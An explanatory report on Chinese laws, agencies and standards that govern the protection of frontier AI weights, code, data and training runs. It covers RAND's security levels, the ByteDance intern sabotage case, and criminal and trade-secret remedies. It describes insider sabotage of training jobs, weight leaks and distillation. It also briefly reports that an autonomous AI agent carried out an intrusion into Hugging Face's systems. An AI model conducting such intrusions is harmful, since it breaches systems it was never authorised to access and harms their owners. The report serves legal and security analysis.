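# How China Governs the Security of Frontier AI Development

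## What has to be protected in frontier AI development, and who is responsible for it in China?

China regulates the security of AI development through both general laws and rules written for AI. The general laws cover crime, trade secrets, computer networks, data, espionage and exports, and several agencies enforce them. Together, these laws and rules help determine how well Chinese companies can protect their work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, from theft, leaks and damage. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are among the Chinese companies building models near that frontier. They release many of their models with open weights, which anyone may download, so they no longer need to keep those weights secret.

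### What a developer can lose

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Whoever holds the file can run the model without repeating the training or keeping the developer's safeguards. The US research organisation RAND (2024) focused on weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* for that reason. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which a thief with the weights would avoid. The thief would still need enough hardware to run the model and some knowledge of its architecture (the basic design), which may be inferable from the weights.

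Model weights are probably a developer's most valuable asset, but the architecture and training data can be harder to guard. The weights can take up terabytes, so copying them takes time and leaves traces, and few staff need to read the whole file. An engineer can memorize the architecture and leave with it. Training data often comes from the open web or commercial suppliers, so the developer never had sole control of it.

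Unpublished methods are even harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to the techniques and know-how that make models better. These are held in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass one on. The main remedy it proposes is compartmentalisation, which limits how many places hold a complete insight and how many people know it. At the highest levels of protection, this means isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work, which are demanding requirements for a research lab.

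Developers also need to protect the integrity of a training run, meaning that its code, data and settings are what the engineers think they are. A large run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. Someone who secretly alters it can waste that time, or leave a flaw that nobody notices until the model is in use. RAND did not study integrity, so its security scale, described below, measures protection against theft and largely leaves out sabotage.

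RAND also excluded models whose weights are already public, since securing one copy of a file is pointless when anyone can download it. A Chinese company that plans an open release therefore needs to protect the weights only until release day, but it needs to protect its training code, data, methods and the integrity of its runs throughout.

### Four harms

Theft of weights has the thinnest public record. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review whose advisory panel includes a nominee from China, found no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025. Two earlier incidents came close. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online. In January 2024, an employee of a customer of Mistral, a French developer, leaked one of Mistral's models. RAND counts one of these incidents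 as a leak of a leading model of its time, and the other as arguably one. Neither incident involved an intruder breaking into the developer's systems.

As of December 2026, the finding appears to hold for the finished weights of frontier models, but it is now doubtful for weights in general. Fireworks AI, a US company that runs and trains models for over 10,000 customers, disclosed in November that a breach in early October had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), on the Chinese news site DoNews, specifies that unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers were affected. Neither account identifies these as frontier models. The attackers do not seem to have been after the weights, since 杨 describes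 a criminal group looking for access tokens to resell.

The lack of a confirmed theft is also weaker evidence than it seems. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state operations they knew of never became public.

A data leak can expose information without exposing a model. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, found that an intruder had accessed some of its internal datasets and several credentials. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system carried out the whole intrusion, and Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models it hosts.

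Sabotage is deliberate damage to training runs, code, data or models, and it need not involve theft. In 2024, for example, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accused an intern of interfering with a training project.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which copies abilities without copying weights. A rival can do this from outside with ordinary accounts, by sending a model many questions and training on the answers. It can also buy records of other people's conversations with the model, which is harder for the developer to stop. Distillation is now the subject of a diplomatic dispute. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports both the American complaints and a Chinese warning of "countermeasures". RAND counts distillation as a route to stealing a model. The legal status of distillation is much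 less clear than that of theft, because the copier may have violated only the terms of service.

### Insiders and the five security levels

An insider is an employee, intern or contractor with authorised access to a developer's systems. Most of a developer's defences are aimed at outsiders, so someone who already has a login does not have to get past the firewall. A saboteur with permission to edit training code can also make the damage look like a bug. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed on many points but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Foreign intelligence services and competitors know this too, and RAND's list of attack routes includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job at the target company.

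Defences against insiders also help against outsiders who pose as them. Claims Journal reported that the early October intruders at Fireworks used the company's internal credentials, and a computer system can't easily distinguish such intruders from employees.

RAND's scale, from SL1 to SL5, rates how well a developer protects its model weights, based on the strongest attacker that protection could probably withstand. Each level includes all the measures in the level below it.

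| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical examples | Some of the measures RAND lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Individual professional hackers, capable groups for whom the target is a low priority | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
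| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Tight control over access to weights, interfaces that resist copying, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Leading state-level institutions in their standard operations | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, employee integrity tests |
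| SL5 | The same institutions when the target is a top priority | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most | Storage with no network connection, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers of security |

SL3 is the first level on the scale that addresses insider threats. A company at SL2 may be well run by ordinary commercial standards and still have little defence against its own staff, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level. The experts disagreed on how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted a number in the low tens, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

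Developers do not publish their security level, so outsiders have to estimate it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of unreleased models, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, thought most were between SL2 and SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. If either is right, leading developers can defend against criminals but are seriously vulnerable to determined states.

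Protection at SL5 is partly a government's job. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024 and expected that reaching it would take help from national security agencies. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what mattered most for AI security, and a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a covert foreign attacker, but RAND warns that companies will find weights much harder to secure where a country's intelligence services have a history of using state power for such operations at home. That applies to any country with strong domestic security services, including China.

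### How binding a Chinese rule is

Chinese rules have different legal ranks, and a rule's rank determines what officials can do to a company that breaks it. English-language coverage often calls them all "regulations", which hides the difference between a criminal statute and a non-binding document.

| Rank | Who issues it | Example | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, amended from 1 January 2026 | Binds everyone; only a law can create a crime or allow detention |
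| State Council regulation | The State Council, China's cabinet | Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since 1 January 2025 | Binds everyone; can set fines and revoke licences |
| Ministry rule | Ministries and agencies of similar standing | Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023 | Binding, but with limited power to create new penalties |
| Compulsory standard (code GB) | National standards authorities | GB 45438-2025 on labelling AI-generated content, in force since 1 September 2025 | Binding on the products and services it covers |
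| Recommended standard (code GB/T) | National standards authorities | GB/T 45654-2025 on generative AI services, in force since 1 November 2025 | Voluntary, unless a binding rule or a contract brings it in |
| Policy framework | Various bodies | AI Safety Governance Framework, September 2024, second version September 2025 | No legal force |

A lower rule may not contradict a higher one. When courts review an official decision, they must apply laws and State Council regulations but only "refer to" ministry rules, and they can decline to apply a ministry rule that conflicts with a higher one. Where no law or State Council regulation already sets a penalty, ministry rules can provide for little more than warnings, public criticism and capped fines.

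Recommended standards are less optional in practice than they appear in the table. A regulator deciding whether a company took "necessary measures" needs a benchmark, and the recommended standard is usually the one available. Ignoring it is not in itself illegal, but a company that does so may have trouble passing an inspection or getting an approval.

Drafts have no force at all. Chinese agencies routinely publish them for comment, and the final text can look quite different or never appear.

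### Which agency does what

No single agency is responsible for protecting AI development. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) comes closest, as the main regulator of online services, data and public AI services. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes its remit as internet content, cybersecurity oversight and the regulation of algorithms, including the register where companies file them. CAC is also an office of the Communist Party's central commission on cyberspace, which gives it more influence than an ordinary regulator.

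The police, under the Ministry of Public Security, investigate computer crime and criminal theft of trade secrets. They also run the Multi-Level Protection Scheme, which requires computer systems to be graded into five levels, each with its own security requirements. These levels are unrelated to RAND's. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is the civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service. It takes over when a foreign government or organisation may be behind a theft, or when state secrets are involved, and its officers have the same investigative powers as the police in these cases.

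Two agencies deal with the commercial side. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) enforces trade-secret rules administratively, so a company can complain to it without suing or persuading the police to open a case. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers export controls on technology, including the catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees telecoms companies and data security in industry, and it both promotes and supervises the AI sector. TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, including those for AI, does not punish anyone, but it has influence because other agencies use its documents to judge companies.

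One incident can involve several of these bodies. If an employee copied a Chinese developer's unreleased weights and took them to a rival abroad, the police, SAMR, MOFCOM and the MSS could all have grounds to act, and so could CAC if the files included personal or other regulated data.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. It covers food safety and workplace safety as well as national security, cybersecurity and data security. English-speaking AI specialists usually use "safety" when the concern is a model causing harm and "security" when it is someone attacking or stealing the model. Chinese official texts can use *anquan* for either, often without specifying which.

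The title of the recommended standard GB/T 45654-2025 uses *anquan* twice. The first is in "cybersecurity technology", the name of the series. The second is in "basic *anquan* requirements for generative AI services", where English versions translate it sometimes as "safety" and sometimes as "security". Much of the standard concerns illegal or unwanted content in training data and in a model's answers, so a reader who sees "basic security requirements" could easily and wrongly expect it to focus on protecting model weights.

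Translating *anquan* as "safety" can also mislead. The AI Safety Governance Framework has "safety" in its official English title but only *anquan* in its Chinese one, and it covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm that the systems cause. A Chinese official who calls for cooperation on AI *anquan* could mean preventing accidents, stopping criminal misuse, controlling content or protecting the state. "Safety" makes the offer sound closer to Western AI safety research than it may be, while "security" makes it sound more like a military or intelligence matter. The surrounding text usually shows which meaning is intended. The meaning of a required *anquan* assessment, for example, depends on whether the assessor examines the model's answers or the servers that hold its weights.

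## What law applies when an insider sabotages a training run?

China has no specific offence of sabotaging an AI model. A prosecutor would have to charge the insider with one of several general offences, which legislators wrote with hackers, vandals and vengeful workers in mind. The company can also dismiss and sue the insider, as ByteDance did with an intern, Tian Keyu, in the best-known Chinese case. None of the detailed press accounts of that case mentions a criminal charge.

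### What happened at ByteDance

Tian joined ByteDance's commercialisation technology team as an intern in 2021 and stayed for three years, mostly while he was a graduate student at Peking University. In 2024 he was working on an image generator called VAR. Colleagues were building a video generator called Goku, and both projects needed many GPUs, the chips used for training.

申妈的朋友圈's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, summarises an internal ByteDance notice of 5 November 2024. According to ByteDance, its intern Tian Keyu was unhappy with how the team allocated resources, and in June and July 2024 he wrote and altered code to attack a research project's training jobs, which wasted resources. The company ended his internship in August. It also informed his university and two industry anti-fraud alliances.

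In October 2024 a much larger version of the story spread online, claiming that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 GPUs and caused losses above $10 million. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, repeated the $10 million figure in English. ByteDance confirmed the dismissal but called the numbers seriously exaggerated. According to TechNode (2024), it also claimed that the interference had not affected official projects or other business.

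Tian gave his own account in a podcast on 12 October 2026. *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, compares it with the other accounts. Tian said a new intern had been taking colleagues' GPUs and shutting down their programs, and that the team's manager had not fixed the problem. He said he therefore had a GPT model write a program that froze or stopped that intern's jobs, and used it about five times in about ten days. He accepted that this was wrong, but denied touching anyone else's experiments or having been short of GPUs.

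Within hours, a statement backed by five named former colleagues contradicted nearly all of this. 虎嗅网's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026), on a Chinese business site, has the fullest summary. The colleagues say the sabotage ran from March to July 2024, and that Tian corrupted a copy of some weights that another project relied on, then altered the software library that the whole training cluster shared, so that the damage looked like random faults. At the worst point Goku could not train for two or three hours without breaking, and staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching it around the clock. Tian allegedly sat in on the debugging meetings and adjusted his code based on what he heard.

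The colleagues' backgrounds give their account some credibility. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) checked the backgrounds of three of them and found that all had interned at ByteDance and two were joint first authors on Goku. But the colleagues are also the injured party, and no court is known to have ruled on their allegations.

### The offences that could fit

China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) gives the four relevant articles in English. The legislature amended the law again in 2023, as the title of LexisNexis' *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2023)* indicates, but that amendment dealt with bribery and corruption and did not change these articles.

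The loss thresholds for Articles 285 and 286 come from a joint interpretation by China's top court and top prosecutor's office, in force since 1 September 2011. DigiChina's *Interpretation Concerning Applicable Law in Handling Criminal Cases* (2011) reproduces it in Chinese and English. The thresholds for Articles 275 and 276 come from standards for opening a criminal case that the top prosecutor's office and the Ministry of Public Security issued in 2008.

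| Offence | What the prosecutor must show | Lowest qualifying loss | Prison term | Term in graver cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 286, damaging a computer information system | The person disrupted the system, altered its data or programs, or spread a destructive program, with serious consequences | 10,000 yuan | Up to 5 years | 5 years or more, from a loss of 50,000 yuan |
| Article 285, first paragraph, intrusion into a specially protected system | The person broke into a system used for state affairs, national defence or cutting-edge science and technology | None | Up to 3 years | None |
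| Article 285, second paragraph, unlawfully taking data or control | The person broke in, or used other technical means, to take data or control the system | 10,000 yuan | Up to 3 years | 3 to 7 years, from a loss of 50,000 yuan |
| Article 276, sabotaging production or business | The person acted from spite, revenge or another personal motive, and wrecked equipment or disrupted the business by other means | 5,000 yuan | Up to 3 years | 3 to 7 years, no national figure |
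| Article 275, intentional damage to property | The person deliberately destroyed or damaged someone's property | 5,000 yuan | Up to 3 years | 3 to 7 years, no national figure |

Sabotage can also qualify on grounds other than loss. Under Article 286, it is enough to stop the main software or hardware of ten systems from working normally, or to change data on twenty. Under Articles 275 and 276, three separate acts are enough.

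**Article 286** is the closest match and carries the heaviest sentence. Its first paragraph applies when someone interferes with a system's functions so that it fails (literally, "cannot operate normally"). The second paragraph covers changes to data or application programs and does not mention failure. Both require a breach of "state regulations", so breaking a company rule is not enough. This requirement is easy to meet because the State Council's *中华人民共和国计算机信息系统安全保护条例* (1994) forbids anyone to endanger the security of a computer information system and defines such systems broadly enough to include a training cluster. The third paragraph covers viruses and other destructive programs, which under the 2011 interpretation include programs that trigger themselves under preset conditions.

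ByteDance's version fits the second paragraph well, since the company accuses Tian of altering code. All three paragraphs could apply to the former colleagues' version, because they also describe a back door that set off later attacks automatically. Tian's version is the hardest to bring under this article, because stopping a job leaves the program and the machine unchanged, and a defence lawyer would argue that Tian had altered nothing.

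The thresholds are very low by the standards of AI training. If a GPU costs 10 yuan an hour (a round figure for illustration), a job on 100 GPUs uses 1,000 yuan of computing an hour. Ruining ten hours of that work reaches the 10,000 yuan threshold. Ruining 50 hours, or five hours on 1,000 GPUs, reaches 50,000 yuan, where the minimum sentence becomes five years. A prosecutor who can prove deliberate interference with a large run can probably also meet the threshold for the more serious category.

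**Article 285** covers intrusion into computer systems, and it may apply even to an insider who already has some access. A guiding case that the top prosecutor's office published in 2017 treats logging in beyond one's authorisation as intrusion. Tian's permissions would therefore matter a great deal. The former colleagues say that only he and the owner had logged in to the machine where they found altered code, but it isn't clear whether he was allowed to.

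Under the first paragraph of Article 285, intruding into a computer system in the field of "cutting-edge science and technology" is an offence even if the intruder does nothing further. No published list settles whether a private company's AI cluster counts. Under the 2011 interpretation, doubtful cases go to the department in charge of computer security at provincial level or above, which in practice means the police. If leading AI labs were found to qualify, they would have much stronger protection than an ordinary business.

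**Article 276**, an older offence, fits Tian's own account. He described retaliating against a colleague with about five acts, and the 2008 standards require only three. Sabotage of "production or business operations" would be harder to prove, because ByteDance itself insisted that the target was a research project and that its business was unaffected. It is also arguable whether "other means" must resemble the acts the article names, such as smashing machines and slaughtering farm animals. Courts in Nanjing took a broad view in a case that ended in 2016, when they convicted two people who had placed masses of fake orders with a rival's online shop so that the platform would penalise it.

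**Article 275** is the weakest fit. The GPUs were not damaged, and wasted hours are hard to describe as damaged property. Corrupting a weights file causes almost no loss if a clean copy exists. In the colleagues' account of the first attack, the project's author fixed the problem by downloading the weights again. The article would be more useful if a saboteur destroyed the only copy of an unreleased model.

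When one act fits several offences, Chinese courts generally convict on the one with the heaviest penalty, which would usually be Article 286. The defence could argue that Article 287 applies instead, under which someone who uses a computer to commit another crime is convicted of that other crime. The insider would then be convicted under Article 276, which carries a maximum sentence of seven years.

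If the intern had also copied code or weights, trade-secret offences would come in as well.

### What is hard to prove

Articles 275 and 286 apply only to deliberate acts, and Article 276 requires a personal motive as well. Researchers routinely edit shared code, stop jobs and break things by accident, so an altered file is weak evidence of intent. Concealment is better evidence. Tian's former colleagues say that he disguised the traces of his edits, and that they found a folder of scripts for disrupting training in his personal directory. When his manager first asked why he had logged in to the affected machine, he reportedly said he wanted to study the code. That explanation is hard to disprove from a login record, and the matter went no further until his colleagues found the scripts the next day.

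Large training runs also fail without sabotage. 虎嗅网 cites Meta's figures for Llama 3, whose training on 16,384 GPUs was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or almost eight times a day. A prosecutor would have to separate the crashes a saboteur caused from those that would have happened anyway. If the saboteur was careful, even the company may not know which are which. The former colleagues say months of unexplained failure led some of the team to doubt their own technical judgement.

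The loss is also hard to value. The 2011 interpretation counts users' direct economic loss and the necessary cost of restoring data and functions. Rented computing time should qualify as direct loss. It is less clear how to value time on chips the company already owns, or whether months of debugging by engineers count as restoration. A delayed product launch probably doesn't count at all. The company supplies most of the evidence, and it has reasons both to understate and to overstate the loss. In October 2024 ByteDance publicly played down the damage, and a month later it was asking a court for 8 million yuan in compensation.

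The law is hardest to apply to sabotage that leaves the system running. An attacker can make a model learn slightly worse while every machine appears to work normally, so it is hard to argue that the system "cannot operate normally". Two guiding cases from the Supreme People's Court support different answers. In one of them, Guiding Case 145 (2020), the defendants had changed data on other people's servers without substantially damaging the servers' functions. The court held that this was unlawful control under Article 285 and fell outside Article 286.

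Guiding Case 104, from 2018, is better for a prosecutor. Officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton yarn into the intake of an air-quality monitor, which kept running but produced false readings. The court convicted them under Article 286. A training run that continues but produces a damaged model looks more like the air monitor, because the system is meant to produce correct output. A court could still go the other way. 杨's *我国数据犯罪的司法困境与出路* counts the Xi'an case among several that left judges unsure how to classify new techniques, and argues that Chinese courts have blurred offences against data with offences against computer systems.

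### Suing and dismissing the saboteur

In the second quarter of 2026, ByteDance dismissed 114 people for misconduct of all kinds, referred eight to the judicial authorities on suspicion of crimes and sued six, according to 中新经纬's *字节通报二季度违规案例* (2026). A company insider told 申妈的朋友圈 that ByteDance treated Tian differently at first because he was a student, and left the matter to his university. The insider said that Tian then repeatedly blamed other interns and told the police he was the victim of false rumours, so the company sued him to show that it was serious. Tian denies blaming anyone and says he went to the police to find out who had written the posts about him.

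The Haidian District People's Court in Beijing accepted ByteDance's suit against the intern on 25 November 2024. ByteDance asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Reuters called it unusual to sue an intern, and to seek such a large sum from one (*ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says*, The Star, 2024).

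The court ordered Tian to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract. It rejected the company's 8 million yuan claim, which was brought in tort (the law of wrongful harm), and its demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. The first judgment had not been published, so the court's reasoning is unknown.

Accounts of the sum also differ. 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on a copy of the ruling, that Tian had to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit all his wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of intern pay plus some of the company's legal costs. If he is right, the award is a very poor measure of what the sabotage cost.

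Whether the company sues in tort or contract affects how much it can recover. Under the Civil Code, in force since 2021, a person who wrongfully damages another's property owes the value of the loss, and the claimant has to prove that value and that the defendant caused the loss. Damages for breach of contract are limited to losses that the person in breach could have foreseen when making the contract. A student signing an internship agreement might foresee losing the pay, but would hardly foresee owing the cost of months of training a video model.

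The Labour Contract Law lets an employer dismiss someone immediately, without severance pay, for a serious breach of its rules, but it also gives ordinary employees further protection. It bars employers from writing fixed penalties into contracts, except for training costs and for confidentiality or non-compete duties, so a company can't set damages for sabotage in advance. The company can claim its actual losses, but if it deducts them from wages, a 1994 rule limits the deduction to 20% of each month's pay and requires that the employee still receive at least the local minimum wage.

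Interns often fall outside these rules. A 1995 Ministry of Labour opinion does not treat students who work in their spare time as employees, and courts commonly handle internships as ordinary civil contracts. Tian's three years are hard to describe as spare-time work, and it isn't known how the court classified him. But forfeiting all of an employee's pay would be hard to reconcile with the 20% limit, which suggests that the court did not see him as an employee. If so, an intern is easier to dismiss than an employee and may lose more of their wages, though few interns could pay millions in damages.

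The breach-of-contract ruling does not settle whether the conduct was a crime, because a civil court deciding a contract claim does not rule on criminal guilt. A DoNews report, *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒* (杨, 2026), goes too far in describing the ruling as meaning that the conduct fell short of a crime. The time limit for prosecution has not run out. It is five years for offences with a maximum of three years in prison, so the earliest deadline is in 2029, and at least ten years for Article 286.

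Tian's career has recovered. According to 虎嗅网, an AI company withdrew a job offer to him after the dismissal. But VAR won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, about ten days after the court accepted the suit. By October 2026 investors had put nearly $30 million into his start-up, valuing it at $200 million.

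## How does trade-secret law protect weights, code and training data?

ByteDance accused its intern of damaging training jobs, whereas an insider who copies weights, code or data and takes them to another company faces trade-secret law. The main statute is the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which the legislature revised on 27 June 2025, effective 15 October. SAMR, the market regulator, can fine infringers, courts can award damages, and the Criminal Law covers more serious cases. Closed weights fit the legal definition of a trade secret fairly easily, but it is harder to prove what a rival did with them and to calculate the loss.

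### Three tests and four assets

*Anti–Unfair Competition Law (Revision)* (Wei, 2025) shows that the definition of a trade secret is the same in the law's 2019 and 2025 texts. Under Article 10, technical, business or other commercial information is protected as a trade secret only if the public does not know it, it has commercial value, and its holder has taken suitable measures to keep it confidential.

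| Asset | Unknown to the public? | Commercial value? | Protective measures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed weights file | Yes, while only the developer and partners bound to secrecy hold it | Yes, it spares a rival the cost of training | Depends on access limits, logs and contracts |
| Training recipe | Only the parts that nobody has published and specialists don't already know | Yes, including records of what failed | Harder, because the know-how is spread over chats, documents and memories |
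| Curated dataset | Often, if selecting, cleaning or labelling produced something new | Yes, if it improves a model or saves work | Depends on suppliers and labelling contractors as well as staff |
| Open-weight model | No, from the day of release | Yes, but this no longer matters | None that would help after release |

Selling access to a model does not make its weights public, because customers see only the model's answers. The weights could become public if the developer gives customers a copy to run on their own machines without requiring them to keep it confidential.

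Chinese developers often publish long technical reports, and any part of the training recipe that appears in them is no longer secret. The data mix, the order of the steps and the settings that failed may still be secret.

Article 13, which the 2025 revision expanded, also protects datasets. It forbids a business to use fraud or coercion, or get round technical protections, to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds. The data need not be secret, which helps a developer whose training data came largely from the open web. The fines are the same as for trade secrets, but punitive damages in unfair-competition cases are in principle available only for trade secrets, as 程锡佩 and 易俊 (2026) point out in a note on the Supreme People's Court's new rules.

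An open-weight model's weights lose trade-secret protection on release, although licence terms and copyright may still restrict how people use them. An employee who leaked the weights a week before release would have infringed the trade secret, because infringement depends on whether the information was secret at the time of the act.

### What the 2026 provisions add

SAMR's new provisions took effect on 1 June 2026 and replaced rules from 1995. The official Chinese text, *商业秘密保护规定* (2026), lists data, algorithms, computer programs and code as technical information. It does not mention model weights, but the list is open-ended and weights are data in any ordinary sense. SAMR seems willing to read the list broadly. In August 2026 it publicised a case that extended protection beyond source code to other technical information behind an industry-specific model, according to MLex's *China charts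 broader trade secret protection for specialized AI models* (2026).

Under one clause, public information that someone has organised, improved or processed into something new can count as secret, so curated datasets may qualify. Under another, interim results and failed experiments can have commercial value, so a log of unsuccessful training runs may qualify too.

The document is a ministry rule, though some English accounts, such as National Law Review's *China’s State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Regulations* (2026), call it "regulations". China IPR's *New Trade Secret Protection Rules in China* (2026) stresses that the rule governs SAMR's own enforcement and cannot widen the statute, especially in civil or criminal cases.

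The clause on copying is the most useful one against insiders. Under this clause, it is improper to download or send a secret to a mailbox, cloud drive or device that the holder does not control when authorisation is missing, exceeded or expired. An engineer who is allowed to read a weights file at work therefore infringes by uploading it to a private account, even if no one ever runs the model.

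SAMR's officers can enter premises, question people, copy records, seize property and look into bank accounts. They can order an infringer to stop, confiscate its illegal gains and fine it 100,000 to 1 million yuan, or 1 million to 5 million yuan in serious cases. The 2019 law already allowed fines of up to 5 million yuan, and the 2025 revision only raised the minimum for serious cases from 500,000 to 1 million. DLA Piper's *China strengthens trade secret protections* (2026) presents the fines as a significant escalation, but it compares them with the 1995 rules.

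#### Protecting the secret

The provisions give these examples of suitable measures:

- confidentiality agreements, staff rules and training
- restricted entry to laboratories and offices
- graded permissions, data masking and activity logs for remote work and cross-border projects
- marking, isolating or encrypting secrets and limiting who can reach them
- limits on accessing, storing or copying files on computers and networks
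- requiring departing staff to return or delete what they hold and to stay silent afterwards

These are ordinary measures, and a company at RAND's SL2 would have many of them. The law requires only reasonable protection, so a developer does not have to show that it could have stopped a determined spy. The measures must, however, suit the nature and value of the secret. A signed confidentiality agreement might be enough for a price list, but if every employee could open the folder holding the weights of a company's best model, a defence lawyer would have a good argument that the agreement alone was not enough.

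Companies have little official guidance on how far to go in protecting trade secrets. According to a January 2026 drafting document for a Guangdong provincial standard, a search of the national standards database found no national or industry standard on the subject.

#### Hiring a rival's staff

A company may legally hire a competitor's engineer, but it infringes if it induces the engineer to bring secrets along. Under the provisions, even an implied promise of a job or reward counts as inducement. A company that receives the secret is also liable if it knew or should have known where the secret came from. SAMR considers how confidential the information was, how the company got it, what it paid, its relationship with the owner and normal practice in the industry. A start-up that paid a new recruit ten times the usual salary and had a frontier model a month later would find it hard to show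 that it didn't know the source.

The Supreme People's Court has made the same problem a priority. Mondaq's *SPC Released Guiding Cases on Boosting Judicial IP Protection for Technological Innovation* describes one of the court's seven guiding cases as trade-secret theft by poaching employees.

### When copying is a crime

Article 219 of the Criminal Law, whose present wording comes from the eleventh amendment, in force since 1 March 2021, punishes obtaining a trade secret by theft, bribery, fraud, coercion, electronic intrusion or other improper means, and disclosing or using a secret obtained that way. It also punishes disclosing or using a trade secret in breach of a duty of confidentiality. If the circumstances are serious, the penalty is up to three years in prison, a fine, or both. If they are particularly serious, it is three to ten years in prison and a fine.

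A joint interpretation by the top court and the top prosecutor's office, in force since 26 April 2025, defines those terms. Illegal copying counts as theft, and using a computer system beyond one's authority counts as electronic intrusion. Circumstances are serious if the owner lost or the offender gained at least 300,000 yuan, which China Daily's *SPC and SPP issue judicial interpretation clarifying criminal threshold* (2025) converts to about $41,000. The threshold is 100,000 yuan for someone punished for the same conduct within the previous two years. Circumstances are particularly serious if the amount reaches 3 million yuan, ten times the ordinary threshold, or if the infringement drives the owner out of business.

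The ordinary threshold is thirty times the one for damaging a computer system, but still low for a frontier model. What matters more is how the court measures the loss:

- If someone obtained the secret improperly but nobody has yet used or disclosed it, the loss can be a reasonable licence fee.
- If someone obtained it improperly and then used or disclosed it, the loss can be the owner's lost profit, or the licence fee if that is higher.
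- If someone who held the secret lawfully broke a duty of confidentiality, the loss can be the owner's lost profit, and there is no licence fee to fall back on.
- If the secret became public or was lost, the loss can be its commercial value, taking account of what it cost to develop and what it earned.

The loss also includes the cost of repairing security and limiting the damage to the business. The cost of training a model counts directly toward the loss only in the last case, when the secret is gone.

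The difference between the second and third cases gives prosecutors a reason to focus on copying. An engineer with lawful access who passes on details from memory falls under the third case, where a young company with no profits to lose may show almost no loss. If he also copied the file without permission, he falls under the second, where the loss is at least the licence fee.

### Who has to prove what in a civil case

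In most civil cases the claimant has to prove its whole case, and Chinese procedure has no general equivalent of American discovery, in which parties obtain each other's documents. A developer rarely has access to the servers where a competitor keeps its model. Article 39 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law shifts some of the burden of proof to the defendant.

Chinese trade-secret law can shift the burden of proof to the defendant on two issues. The first is whether the information is a trade secret. If the developer offers initial evidence that it took protective measures, and reasonably shows infringement, the defendant must prove that the information was not a trade secret. The second is whether the defendant infringed. If the developer's initial evidence reasonably points to infringement, and the developer also shows that the defendant had access to the secret and is using substantially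 the same information, the defendant must prove that it did not infringe. Evidence that the defendant has disclosed or used the secret, or may be about to, has the same effect.

The "substantially the same" test is workable for copied weights if somebody can inspect both files. An exact copy is easy to recognise, and a lightly retrained one should still be numerically close to the original. The test is much harder to apply to a training recipe, because two capable teams can arrive at similar settings independently.

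Burden shifting may not help much in court. China IPR calls its use "spotty" and says that Chinese academics have criticised it. SAMR has its own, narrower version. It may find infringement if the suspect's information is substantially the same as the secret and the suspect was able to obtain the secret, unless the suspect shows a lawful source. This seems to lower the evidentiary hurdles, as Hogan Lovells' *China updates administrative trade secret protection* says, but the complainant must still supply initial evidence that it had a secret.

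Judges can also punish defendants who destroy evidence. China IPR (2026) identifies severe sanctions for this as a trend in the Supreme People's Court's 2025 trade-secret rulings.

### How courts calculate damages

Under Article 22, the developer can recover either its actual loss or the infringer's gains, plus reasonable expenses. Before the 2025 revision, it could claim the infringer's gains only if its own loss was hard to calculate. If neither figure can be established, the court can award up to 5 million yuan. If the infringement was intentional and serious, the court can set damages at one to five times the loss or gains.

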